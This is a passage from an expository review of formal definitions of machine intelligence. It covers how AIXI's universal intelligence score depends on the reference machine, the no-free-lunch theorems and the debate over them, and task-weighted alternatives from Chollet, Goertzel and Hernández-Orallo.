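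Together these results remove much of what seemed to make AIXI special. In 2005 Hutter wrote, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." Leike quotes this sentence and replies that AIXI is a "relative" theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of prior. Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent is at least as good as another in every computable environment and better in some, so we can't rank agents that way either. Later work by Hutter and others is consistent with this. Genewein and colleagues say that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior it uses, but they don't claim that AIXI gets the highest reward in each environment.

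The score is still meaningful once someone has specified a reference machine, because every agent then has a definite score, and whether one agent scores higher than another is a mathematical fact. But "this agent is more intelligent than that one" is incomplete until we name the machine, just as "this city is further away than that one" is incomplete until we say where we are measuring from.

### Why a predictor recovers and an agent may not

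A bad reference machine can also spoil predictions for a while. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a universal prior can spread its weight in any way over sequences of a given finite length, so a predictor might do terribly on the first million bits. It eventually recovers because it receives the correct answer after each guess.

An agent with a dogmatic prior never gets this kind of correction, because what it sees depends on what it does. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, and that its estimate of its future reward becomes accurate in the long run. In the slot-machine example, AIXI correctly believes that the left lever pays 0.05. It is wrong about the right lever, but it never pulls that lever, so it sees nothing that contradicts its belief.

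The contrast is clearest when the task is to predict a sequence. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly and 0 for each one it gets wrong. Leike and Hutter imagine a policy that is right about every third bit, so it earns 1/3 on average. With that policy as its dogma, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, while an agent guessing at random would get half. AIXI may even work out what the next bit will be, since it can infer from a reward of 0 that the other answer was correct. It still gives the wrong answer because, under its prior, the right one leads to hell. Solomonoff induction doesn't have this problem with the same sequence, because its guesses have no consequences.

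The problem disappears if the agent maximizes only its next reward, because a threat about the future then can't influence its choice. With a horizon of one step, AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences with any universal prior.

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts later rewards has to collect reward early, when it knows little and relies heavily on its prior. If trying something new is too risky under that prior, the agent doesn't try it, and the prior's bias remains. This can happen even if nobody has rigged the prior. Leike describes a result by Laurent Orseau, the "good enough effect", which applies to AIXI on every universal prior. In some environments AIXI eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worthwhile, so it doesn't discover a better option that opens up later. The dogmatic prior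 is an extreme case, in which the agent may not explore even once.

Designers can reduce this problem by giving AIXI an extra incentive to explore, but an agent that tries everything will also try the actions that really do lead to permanent disaster.

More exploration would help an agent that starts with a bad prior, but it wouldn't make the score neutral, because what an agent learns doesn't change the weights in the score. An agent that explores very well would still score near the bottom under a reference machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that penalizes exploration.

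### What the proofs leave open

Hibbard, Leike and Hutter all designed their machines to produce a particular failure. Their theorems establish that such machines exist, but not how common they are or whether a machine chosen for other reasons would behave the same way. A defender of the score could accept every proof and reply that nobody would sensibly use a reference machine with the rules of chess, or a bias against the right-hand lever, built into it.

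Leike and Hutter partly agree. They call the machines behind the indifference and dogmatic priors unnatural and hope their examples will guide the search for a natural one. But the reply only works if we can say what makes a machine natural without first deciding which environments should count. The machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to two buttons is easy to reject. Choosing between two reasonable-looking machines that give slightly different weights to thousands of simple environments is much harder, and the ranking of two similar agents could depend on that choice. The theorems don't establish how large the differences between ordinary machines are.

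In some settings, the choice of prior stops mattering in the long run. The two-button example and the dogmatic prior both depend on environments in which one action has permanent consequences. The best-known exception, the ergodic Markov decision process, rules these out. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The process is ergodic if the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does, so no mistake is final. Hutter proved that an agent that maximises its expected reward, as AIXI does, eventually does as well as possible in every ergodic process with finitely many states, provided that its effective horizon grows without limit. The effective horizon is roughly how far ahead the agent looks when it chooses an action.

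The proof works because thoroughly exploring a finite process takes a fixed number of steps. Suppose it takes 1,000. For an agent that looks 2,000 steps ahead, that is half the steps it considers, so a prior that makes exploration look unpromising can deter it from exploring. For an agent that looks a million steps ahead, the same exploration takes up only 0.1% of them. As the horizon grows, this share becomes negligible and the prior can no longer prevent exploration.

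Leike sets two conditions. The agent's horizon must grow, because with a bounded horizon a dogmatic prior can still trap the agent, even in an ergodic process. The agent's prior must also cover only ergodic processes, so that it gives no weight to a hell the agent can't leave. AIXI doesn't meet this second condition, because its prior includes every computable environment, including those with traps. The universal intelligence score covers the same environments, so limiting it to ergodic processes would give up the breadth that made it look neutral.

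## The no-free-lunch theorems and what they rule out

A badly chosen reference machine distorts the universal intelligence score by giving a few environments nearly all the weight. Weighting every problem equally would avoid this, but it is only possible for a finite set of problems. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every method then gets the same average score, so the average can't distinguish a good learner from a bad one.

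### Counting the functions that fit

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example that requires only counting. Suppose a function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. A learner sees that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict what it maps 0 to.

The three observations leave 16 values open, and each could be any of 19 numbers, so 19^16 functions, or about 288 quintillion, fit the data. Fixing the output for input 0 leaves 15 values open, so 19^15 of these functions, or about 15 quintillion, give 0 for 0. The same number give 1, and likewise for every other output up to 18. If all the functions count equally, any answer is right for one in 19 of them, however the learner arrived at it. This includes 0, the answer most people would give because the function seems to return whatever number it receives.

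The same argument works for any finite number of inputs and outputs. With n inputs, k possible outputs and m observations, k^(n−m) functions fit the data. At any unseen input, each possible output is given by k^(n−m−1) of them.

A learner that prefers simple formulas can still do badly if the truth is a more complicated formula that fits the same observations. One such rival is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after dividing by 19, which fits all three observations and gives 9 for 0. Statisticians often advise choosing from a small family of functions, because a large family will probably contain something that fits by luck. That advice doesn't favour straight lines here, because the lines, ax + b, and the functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which include the rival formula, are both families of 361 functions. A learner that considers only straight lines does well if the truth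 is a line and badly if it is the rival formula, and the reverse is true of a learner that uses the other family.

The three observations don't favour the straight lines, so the learner has to supply that preference. Researchers call it an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well.

### The theorem for learning

Schaffer in 1994 and David Wolpert in 1996 published the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning, in which a program studies labelled examples and then labels new ones. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) introduces it with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on the previous days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every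 method is right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and on no days in the remaining history.

To see why, suppose we choose the days on which a given method guesses right. This determines the whole history, because there are only two possible breakfasts. Over three days there are 8 such choices, and each produces a different one of the 8 histories. So a method that expects tomorrow's breakfast to be like today's does no better, averaged over those histories, than one that expects the opposite.

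The full theorem counts only errors on new examples, because a method could get the old ones right by memorising them. If there are two possible labels and every way of labelling the examples is given equal weight, every method has an expected error of 1/2. Wolpert's version also allows labels to be partly random. The result assumes that answers are scored only as right or wrong, and it may not hold for other ways of scoring errors.

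The theorems apply even to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. The researcher holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and keeps the one that best predicts the part held back. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that predicts it worst. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation on as many problems as it loses to it, if we weight each win by its size. He doubts that any scientist would use anti-cross-validation, but argues that scientists' preference for cross-validation must depend on some assumption about the world, which nobody has managed to write down mathematically.

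### The theorem for search

Wolpert and William Macready published a similar theorem for search in 1997. The task is to find the best of a finite number of options by trying them one at a time, as a chemist might look for the most effective mixture of drugs. A search method chooses each option based on the results so far and never repeats one. If every possible assignment of results to options counts equally, all search methods do equally well on average, so a method that moves towards better results finds the best option no sooner than one that moves towards worse results.

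In practice nobody faces every possible assignment of results to options, so it matters whether the theorem also holds for smaller sets of functions. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which it does. A set of functions is closed under permutation if shuffling a function's results among the options always gives a function in the set. When the functions in a finite set are equally likely, all search methods have the same average performance, by every measure of performance, if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

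For example, suppose one of four boxes contains a prize. The four possible positions form a closed set, because moving the prize always gives another of the four. Whatever order we open the boxes in, we need 2.5 attempts on average to find the prize. Now add a fifth possibility, that the first two boxes both contain prizes. The set is no longer closed, because moving the two prizes to a different pair of boxes gives an arrangement outside the set. If we open the boxes from left to right, we now find a prize after 2.2 attempts on average. If we start with the last two boxes, we need 2.6.

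Very few sets of functions are closed under permutation. With four boxes that can each be full or empty, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of functions meet this condition. With five boxes, it is 63 out of more than 4 billion. These proportions don't settle whether the condition ever holds in practice, because real problems are not random sets. But Igel and Toussaint also show that ordinary regularities are enough to break it. For example, if the options are oven temperatures, it may be that two neighbouring temperatures never produce the best and the worst possible cake. The set of functions with this property isn't closed, because shuffling the results could put the best next to the worst.

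Igel and Toussaint then extend the theorem to functions that are not equally likely. All methods tie if and only if any two functions that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. For example, one prize may be more likely than two, as long as a single prize is equally likely to be in each box. The condition is sufficient because each group of shuffles is a closed set, so the methods tie within every group. It is necessary because, if one function is more likely than its shuffle, we can find two search orders that produce the same sequence of results, one from each function. The two orders produce that sequence with different probabilities, so they score differently on a performance measure that rewards it.

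If we picked the probabilities at random, the chance of meeting this condition would be zero. Igel and Toussaint cautiously call this result the possibility of a "Free Appetizer" rather than a free lunch. If the condition fails, some methods must differ on some measure of performance, but the difference could be tiny, and the theorem doesn't identify the better method.

### Edmonds against universal intelligence

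Legg and Hutter report that Bruce Edmonds used the theorem in 2006 to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Edmonds and Gershenson (2012) set out the reasoning in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*. They argue that intelligence requires learning, and that one learning method can outperform another only by using prior knowledge about the situations it will meet. Every method, however clever, therefore does worse in some situations than another, possibly simpler, method. They conclude that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". In their view, rats can be smarter than humans at navigating mazes, while human intelligence suits life in groups that build up shared knowledge, so there is no single scale with humans at the top. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has also used the theorem to argue against general intelligence.

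Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight environments uniformly. They are right about the standard theorems, but unequal weights can still produce a tie. Igel and Toussaint's condition allows many unequal weightings under which all search methods tie. Leike and Hutter's indifference prior is also unequal, and every agent with a given lifetime gets the same score under it. Weights can distinguish between learners only if they make past experience useful for predicting the future.

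Legg and Hutter also accepted that a more general theorem might limit how high any computable agent can score, although it couldn't limit AIXI, which is uncomputable. They knew of no such theorem, and thought that if one existed, it would suggest their definition was too broad.

Some critics object to the unequal weights themselves. The 2025 paper *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to motivate their definition. The reply to Edmonds won't persuade anyone who shares this view, because it depends on weights they see no reason to accept.

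### A finite version in which every agent ties

Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch result for a modified version of Legg and Hutter's measure. His environments are finite-state machines, each with a table that gives the next state, an observation and a reward for every state and action. Tables with the same number of states have equal weight, and the interaction ends after a fixed number of steps.

Some agents can outscore others even when every environment has equal weight. Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers ten times, and each lever always pays either 0 or 1. The four possible environments are equally weighted: both levers pay, only the left pays, only the right pays, or neither does. An agent that always pulls the left lever earns 10, 10, 0 and 0, which averages 5. An agent that starts with the left lever and switches if it pays nothing earns 10, 10, 9 and 0, which averages 7.25. Learning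 helps because the environment returns to the same state after every pull, so what the agent learned from the first pull is still true for the second.

The theorem holds again if an environment can never return to a state it has left, which Hibbard calls the No Repeating State Condition. Each pull then leads to a new state with its own pair of payments, and all combinations count equally, so an agent can't use the first payment to predict the second. Both agents average 5, and in general every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards.

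For any state and action, the proof pairs each environment that gives a reward of 1 for that action in that state with an otherwise identical environment that gives 0. The agent can't tell the two apart until it takes that action in that state, so it reaches that point equally often in both. At every step, each possible reward therefore occurs equally often across the whole set of environments. This fails without the condition, because the agent might already have visited the state, discovered the reward and changed its behaviour. The ban on trying an option twice serves the same purpose in the search theorem.

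Hibbard thinks the physical universe meets this condition. By the second law of thermodynamics, some irreversible process is presumably always happening somewhere, so the universe never returns to exactly the same state. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones and tend to have similar results. In Hibbard's set of environments, equal weighting removes this advantage, since two almost identical states are no more likely to give the same reward than two completely different ones. He concludes that a useful measure has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

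### How large the advantage is under a universal prior

Equal weights make every learner tie. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, studied how much a universal prior helps on problems with two possible labels. They point out that under a uniform prior, a thousand years of blue skies would make a blue sky tomorrow no more likely than a green one. They replace the uniform prior with Solomonoff's prior, which gives more weight to labellings that a short program can produce.

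They prove that some method then has an expected error below 1/2, provided there are enough examples and the learner has seen all but a fixed number of them. The method in the proof predicts 1 for the remaining labels if every label so far has been 1. The all-1 labelling has a short program, so it keeps a fixed share of the weight however many examples there are. A labelling with a few exceptions among the last examples needs a program that locates them, so its weight shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows.

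The guaranteed advantage may be tiny. If the all-1 labelling has a weight of 1/1,024, for example, the proof guarantees an expected error of about 0.4995 instead of 0.5. Lattimore and Hutter call their result "extremely weak".

They get a much stronger result by considering only problems with a compact solution, instead of averaging over all problems. Their second method picks the simplest rule that fits the training examples. When the training set is a small random sample of a large collection, the error rate on the remaining examples is at most roughly twice the true rule's length in bits, divided by the number of training examples. For a rule of 5,000 bits and a million training examples out of ten million, this bound is about 1%.

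It matters that the training sample is random. Suppose the task is to label the sixteen four-digit strings of 0s and 1s by their first digit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which mislabels the other eight. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that any method would do well with badly chosen training data, even under Solomonoff's prior. Their own method is also uncomputable, although they suggest approximating it with ordinary compression software.

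The advantage is more limited in search. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, prove that some search methods do better than others under a universal prior once there are enough options. For example, if a prize is hidden in one of many boxes, the first box is quicker to describe than most of the others, so it makes sense to open it early. But they also prove that the expected number of attempts still grows in proportion to the number of options, whatever method we use.

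Some problems are simple to describe but hard to solve. In a needle-in-a-haystack problem, one option is good and all the others are equally bad, so a failed attempt gives no clue about where to look next. Finding the good option among a million takes about 500,000 attempts on average if every position is equally likely. Describing the problem takes only about 20 bits for the position, plus a fixed number of bits, say 30, to specify that there is a single needle. A 50-bit description gives each problem a weight of about 2^(−50), and there are about 2^20 such problems, so their combined weight is about 2^(−30). With a billion options, each weight falls to about 2^(−60), but there are about 2^30 problems, so needle problems keep about the same share of the total weight however large the search becomes.

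Even without needles, a short program can defeat any computable method. It simulates the method on every possible problem and outputs one on which the method finds the best option last. The program is only slightly longer than the method, so this worst case also keeps a fixed share of the weight.

Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating these limits, because the fixed shares can be extremely small. For a search method that takes 100 bits to describe, the share in the worst-case argument is around 2^(−100), which guarantees far less than a single attempt even with a trillion options. Two methods could also both need time proportional to the number of options and still differ enormously in speed. The proofs establish that an advantage exists and that it can't change the long-run growth rate of search time, but not how large the advantage is for searches of a practical size.

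### Wolpert's rejoinder

Wolpert doesn't dispute Lattimore and Hutter's proof, but replies that they simply assume a particular prior and show that some algorithms do better under it, which is consistent with his theorem. On his account, a method's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the probabilities of the problems it is applied to. Knowing that the real world isn't uniform doesn't help anyone choose a method, because a non-uniform world could just as well favour a rival method.

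He makes this precise by averaging over priors instead of problems. If one method beats another under some priors, it must do correspondingly worse under the rest. Suppose there are only two possible problems, and method A wins on the first by as much as method B wins on the second. A prior that gives the first problem a 90% chance favours A, and one that gives it a 10% chance favours B by the same amount. Averaging over all possible priors gives each problem a 50% chance, which is the same as averaging uniformly over problems. In this sense, as many priors favour A as favour B.

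Lattimore and Hutter accept that a preference for simplicity is a bias, but they defend it as a universal one that doesn't favour any particular kind of structured problem. That claim is hard to reconcile with Hibbard's proof that a suitable reference machine can make any environment, including chess, the simplest.

### Is the uniform prior neutral?

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert's average over priors counts all priors equally, and that this choice needs a justification just as much as his original choice to count all problems equally.

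They also deny that using a uniform prior means making no assumptions. If every way of labelling the unseen examples is equally likely, no amount of data can help us predict their labels. They cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who describe this as a random universe in which learning is impossible. All learning methods therefore perform equally well there. For a sequence of 1,000 zeros and ones, someone with a uniform prior is more than 99% sure that the share of ones will be between 45% and 55%. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has pointed out that, for infinite sequences, a uniform prior gives a probability of 1 to the set of sequences that no computer could generate, so anyone who adopts it is certain from the start that the world is irregular.

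In his 1996 paper, Wolpert put the burden of proof on an algorithm's users, who must show that the world's true prior suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think many critics accepted this too readily. By claiming that the world has a helpful, non-uniform prior, these critics took on the burden of justifying it, when they should have asked Wolpert to justify his uniform one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also question whether it makes sense to say that the universe assigns probabilities to learning problems.

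The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Wolpert writes that nobody should read the theorems as advocating a uniform prior, which he uses as a mathematical tool. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker theorem that doesn't need a uniform prior. For any method that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another method does well. So no such method can be universal, and every one must have an inductive bias.

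Whether anyone can justify an algorithm despite this is still disputed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the theorems concern algorithms that take only data as input, whereas many standard algorithms also take a model, which is a set of hypotheses that the user supplies. We can then judge such an algorithm by how well it does if the model is right.

In the 19-point example, suppose the user tells the learner that the function is one of the 361 straight lines. Two observations then identify it, because only one line passes through both points. If the user's model is right, a learner that picks the line that fits the data will predict all 17 remaining values correctly, while a learner that deliberately picks a line that doesn't fit will get most of them wrong. The first learner is better relative to the model, even though the two do equally well on average over all 19^19 functions. Sterkenburg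 and Grünwald defend cross-validation against anti-cross-validation in a similar way, and make the same point about Bayesian learning, in which the user supplies a prior.

This reply draws on a debate about David Hume, the 18th-century philosopher who argued that we can't justify expecting the future to resemble the past. Hume thought all such reasoning depends on one general assumption, that nature is uniform. Some recent philosophers answer that each inference depends on its own local assumption. A baker may assume that similar temperatures produce similar cakes without assuming anything about the universe as a whole. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that each local assumption still needs its own justification, and so does whatever supports it, but they think this account is closer to how people investigate things.

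Their argument defends learning algorithms well, but it is less useful for defending a neutral measure of intelligence. The user of an algorithm can choose a model that suits the problem, whereas the designer of a single scale for all agents has no particular problem to guide the choice of a model or reference machine. Critics object to that choice.

### Learning a bias from past problems

Perhaps we can learn from experience which bias to use. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* dismisses the uniform assumption as absurd in any real situation. It adds that the no-free-lunch theorems would make general intelligence "essentially futile", which contradicts our experience. People do learn, and a preference for simple patterns has worked well in the past.

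Ebtekar and colleagues prove that past success can't be the ultimate justification for a bias. Suppose a learner has faced many problems and discovered the complete answer to each, and now wants to use this record to predict the answer to the next one. This is also a learning problem, in which the input is a problem's place in the sequence and the output is its answer. We can number the possible functions and apply the same counting argument as before. Every possible function remains equally common as the answer to the next problem, however many earlier ones the learner has solved.

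For example, a learner might have met a thousand functions on the numbers 0 to 18, all of them straight lines. Any of 19^19 functions could come next. If all sequences of functions count equally, the next function is no more likely to be a straight line than the first one was. To expect another line, the learner must already have a bias towards sequences of problems that continue as they began.

Evolution seems to offer a way around the no-free-lunch theorems, since our microbial ancestors presumably knew very little and yet their descendants can learn. Ebtekar and colleagues test this idea with an imaginary population of creatures whose genes each fix a function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day has a number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number. After days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have been right three times. Will they do better than chance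 on the fourth day?

If the first generation contained every possible function in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 has the right answer on the fourth day, the same proportion as on the first. Natural selection has removed the creatures that failed the earlier tests, but this hasn't made the survivors any more likely to pass the next one.

A small initial bias can change this. Suppose that 1% of the first generation simply return the number they receive, while the functions of the rest are spread evenly over all the possibilities. Only one in 6,859 of the rest survives the first three days, so those that return their number now make up almost 99% of the population, and about 99% of the survivors pass the fourth test. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution started with a bias of this kind, because molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones.

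They conclude that a bias has to come from outside the data, which is part of their case for measuring program length relative to what a learner already knows, its "information vantage point". Anyone who surveys the tasks people have met so far to find neutral weights for an intelligence test faces the same problem, because using the survey assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. The survey may still be a sensible guide.

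### From learners to measures

No method performs better on average than any other when every problem in a suitable finite set counts equally. This is a theorem, so it holds whatever the real world is like.

Another theorem is that every learner needs an inductive bias. This holds whether or not all problems are equally likely, because any method that uses only data fails in some situation where another method succeeds. Neither more data nor a record of earlier problems can remove the need for a bias.

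Edmonds and Gershenson go further and deny that intelligence can be general or that we can rank it on one scale. These theorems don't rule out a meaningful measure of generality. A general learner doesn't have to be the best at everything, just as a decathlete can be a better all-round athlete than a sprinter who beats them over 100 metres. If the weights favour environments with some regularity, one agent can score higher than another because it learns well in many of them. The agent that switched levers scored 7.25 against 5 even under equal weights, because the environments it faced stayed the same long enough for it to learn.

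Officials choose the table that converts decathletes' performances into points, and a different table could produce a different winner. Someone designing an intelligence score faces a similar choice about how much each problem should count. They can't avoid it by counting every possible problem equally, because every system would then get the same score.

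## The case for choosing human-relevant tasks openly

Some researchers argue that if every useful measure of intelligence has to favour some tasks, its designers should say which tasks they chose and why, instead of leaving the choice to a reference machine. Decathlon officials similarly publish their points table, so athletes know what counts and can argue for changing it.

### Chollet's human scope

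In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) chooses the tasks that humans can take on. He points out that the no-free-lunch theorem counts all possible problems equally, whereas our universe, with its particular laws of physics, presents a much narrower range. He also concludes that human intelligence couldn't handle even that range.

He compares intelligence with physical fitness. If we tested people on sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, those who did well on one test would tend to do well on the others, and we could call this common factor general fitness. Human bodies are also adaptable, since they evolved for life on the savanna, yet people climb Everest and swim the Channel. But this doesn't mean that a very fit person could cope with every physical environment, including the surface of Venus or the atmosphere of Jupiter.

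Chollet thinks the mind has similar limits. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers or to plan more than a few years ahead. They are good at two-dimensional navigation puzzles, worse at three-dimensional ones and practically helpless in four dimensions. They can look at a small map of points and quickly find a route through all of them that is nearly the shortest possible. But when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Finding short routes, unlike finding long ones, resembles a problem our ancestors faced. Chollet therefore calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense".

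It follows that a measure needs a scope, but not that the scope has to be human. Chollet defends a human scope on more practical grounds. He argues that we wouldn't care about a system whose abilities had no overlap with ours, or even recognise it as intelligent, and that for now we can meaningfully assess only human-relevant tasks. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and writes, "An anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary."

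### A reference machine inside Chollet's measure

Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires skills, not how skilled it is, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. His formula is

I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)].

Here ω is the value the evaluator places on the task, and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it. The sum covers every course of training C that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that course. P (priors) is the share of the solution the system contained before training. E (experience) is the amount of relevant new information it received during training, measured on the same scale. GD (generalisation difficulty) is the share of the solution that neither the untrained system nor the simplest perfect answer to the training examples supplies.

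Suppose two learners both start with priors of 0.1 and always master a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.6. If ω and θ are both 1, a learner that needs 0.3 of experience scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5, and one that needs 0.9 scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6. A chess program like Deep Blue would score close to 0 even on chess, because its built-in solution leaves it almost nothing to generalise.

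Chollet calls ω, the value given to each task, his measure's "subjective frame of reference". Someone measuring human-like intelligence would set ω to 0 for tasks that have nothing to do with human life. People therefore choose the weights in this measure, whereas the weights in Legg and Hutter's score depend on the reference machine.

The machine still matters, however, because Chollet defines GD, P and E by program length. For generalisation difficulty,

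GD = K(S | R, I₀) / K(S).

S is the shortest program that solves the task, R is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples, and I₀ is the untrained system. The vertical bar means "given", so the top line is the number of bits someone who already has R and I₀ would need to produce S. Chollet assumes a fixed universal machine for measuring these lengths.

One of his own examples shows how much this can matter. A learner has to label points on a line as true or false, and its training examples are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. The simplest rule that fits them is probably "true if the number is above 0", but this mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, so the task has some generalisation difficulty. But a designer could build a universal machine on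 which the nearest-point program is the shortest one that fits the training examples. The generalisation difficulty would then fall to about 0, and the task would add almost nothing to anyone's score.

This dependence is usually milder than in Legg and Hutter's score, where a 5-bit change in complexity can change a weight by a factor of 32. Chollet divides one complexity by another, so 5 bits hardly matter if the solution is 1,000 bits long, but matter a great deal if it is 10 bits long. His measure of experience is less stable because it adds up a difference between two complexities at each step. If changing the machine can alter each complexity by 5 bits, it can alter each difference by 10, so the invariance theorem allows a total change of 10,000 bits over 1,000 steps.

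*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) traces Chollet's definition to Legg and Hutter's and calls both highly subjective, because both treat intelligence as a property of software that acts on the world through an interpreter. More fundamentally, one speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word.

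Nobody can compute Chollet's formula exactly, since it contains K. His practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), doesn't use the formula. Each puzzle gives about three examples of a coloured grid and its transformed version, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that Chollet believes humans have at birth or soon after, such as ideas about objects, counting and simple geometry. The score is the fraction of puzzles solved, so it depends on the choice of puzzles but not on a reference machine.

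### Goertzel's explicit weights

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had already proposed putting the choice of tasks into the formula. Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, wanted to avoid both excessive mathematical generality and excessive anthropomorphism. The following year, Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, introduced "pragmatic general intelligence". He later restated the formula in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021):

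Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ × V(π, μ, g, T), summed over environments μ, goals g and time spans T.

V is how well agent π is expected to achieve goal g in environment μ over the time span T. ν is the weight given to the environment, and γ is the weight given to the goal in that environment. The last factor, τ, is 1 if the time span makes sense for the goal and 0 if it doesn't. For example, ten seconds is too short to judge gardening. Legg and Hutter's weights, 2^(−K), are one possible choice of ν.

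Suppose a robot's owner gives the office a weight of 0.8 and the street 0.2. In the office, deliveries count for 0.9 and guiding visitors for 0.1, while on the street only deliveries count. Robot A scores 0.9 on office deliveries, 0.2 on guiding visitors and 0.3 on the street. Robot B scores 0.7 on everything. Overall, robot A wins by 0.724 to 0.7. If the owner weights the office and the street equally, robot B wins by 0.7 to 0.565. The ranking is as sensitive to the weights as it was to the reference machine, but anyone can see why it changed and argue about whether the street should get half the weight.

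A second version divides each achievement by the computing resources the agent used. With the original weights, if robot A needs two units of computation for everything and robot B needs one, A's score falls to 0.362, below B's.

Goertzel also measures breadth separately from performance, using entropy, which is higher the more evenly an agent's success is spread. With eight equally weighted situations, an agent that does very well in one and fails in the rest has a breadth of 0 bits, while an agent that does equally badly in all eight has the maximum of 3 bits. This distinguishes narrow systems from general ones without assuming that general ones are always better.

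The formula doesn't supply the weights. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, give a reason to take them from the real world. They argue that any intelligence with limited resources will partly reflect the tasks and environments in which it developed. But if we took each system's weights from its own surroundings, a rat's score and a robot's score would be on different scales, and we couldn't tell from the scores which was more intelligent.

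### Environments that contain other agents

In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (2011), Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues wanted realistic tasks that weren't copied from human ones. They object that, on many reference machines, the universal prior gives almost no weight to environments containing other agents. They compare using it to designing an intelligence test for Mars. Human intelligence seems to stand out in social life. In a study they cite, chimpanzees and human children had similar skills with space, quantities and causes, but the children were better at dealing with others.

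However, they also reject a hand-picked set of human environments, because it would abandon the aim of a definition that isn't built around humans and would be useless for testing anything far beyond human intelligence. Their alternative is the "Darwin-Wallace distribution", named after the two discoverers of natural selection. Sampling from it works as follows:

1. Draw an environment μ with probability 2^(−K), using one reference machine.
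2. Draw m agents to live in it, each with probability 2^(−K), using a second reference machine. All the agents have the same "body", meaning the same possible actions and observations.
3. Let them interact, and record each agent's average reward R, which lies between −1 and 1.
4. At every step, remove each agent with probability δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where δ and ε are small settings, and put a new agent in its place.
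5. At every step, also replace the whole environment with probability c, but keep the agents.

After i steps, the probability of a particular environment with particular agents is

p(μ, π₁, …, π_m) = p_E(μ) × q(π₁) × … × q(π_m),

where p_E is the original weighting of environments and q is the weighting of agents after i steps of selection.

If δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, an agent with the maximum reward has a 1% chance of removal at each step, and one with an average reward of 0 has a 26% chance. If their averages stay the same, the first has about a 90% chance of lasting ten steps and the second about 5%. Successful agents therefore accumulate, and newcomers face increasingly capable agents. Occasionally replacing the environment stops agents from merely specialising in one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's team left out reproduction and mutation to isolate how well individuals adapt to each other.

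The procedure still depends on two reference machines, the number of agents, the number of steps, and the settings for removal and replacement. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that these choices produce infinitely many definitions. They note that, in theory, some single reference machine would give roughly the same distribution directly, but that finding it would amount to defining the distribution in the first place. They give a reason for favouring social environments, which an arbitrary choice of machine lacks, but they don't prove that selection makes the starting machines matter less.

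Since the distribution is also uncomputable, they suggest approximating it with a series of tests. Examiners would put agents in shared environments, keep those that earn the most reward, and use them as the other agents in the next, harder test. A very intelligent agent might do badly among simple ones, so examiners might have to readmit it at a higher level. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) restates the idea and adds that human-made agents could join the environments once their intelligence has been assessed.

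### How recent definitions of AGI fix their tasks

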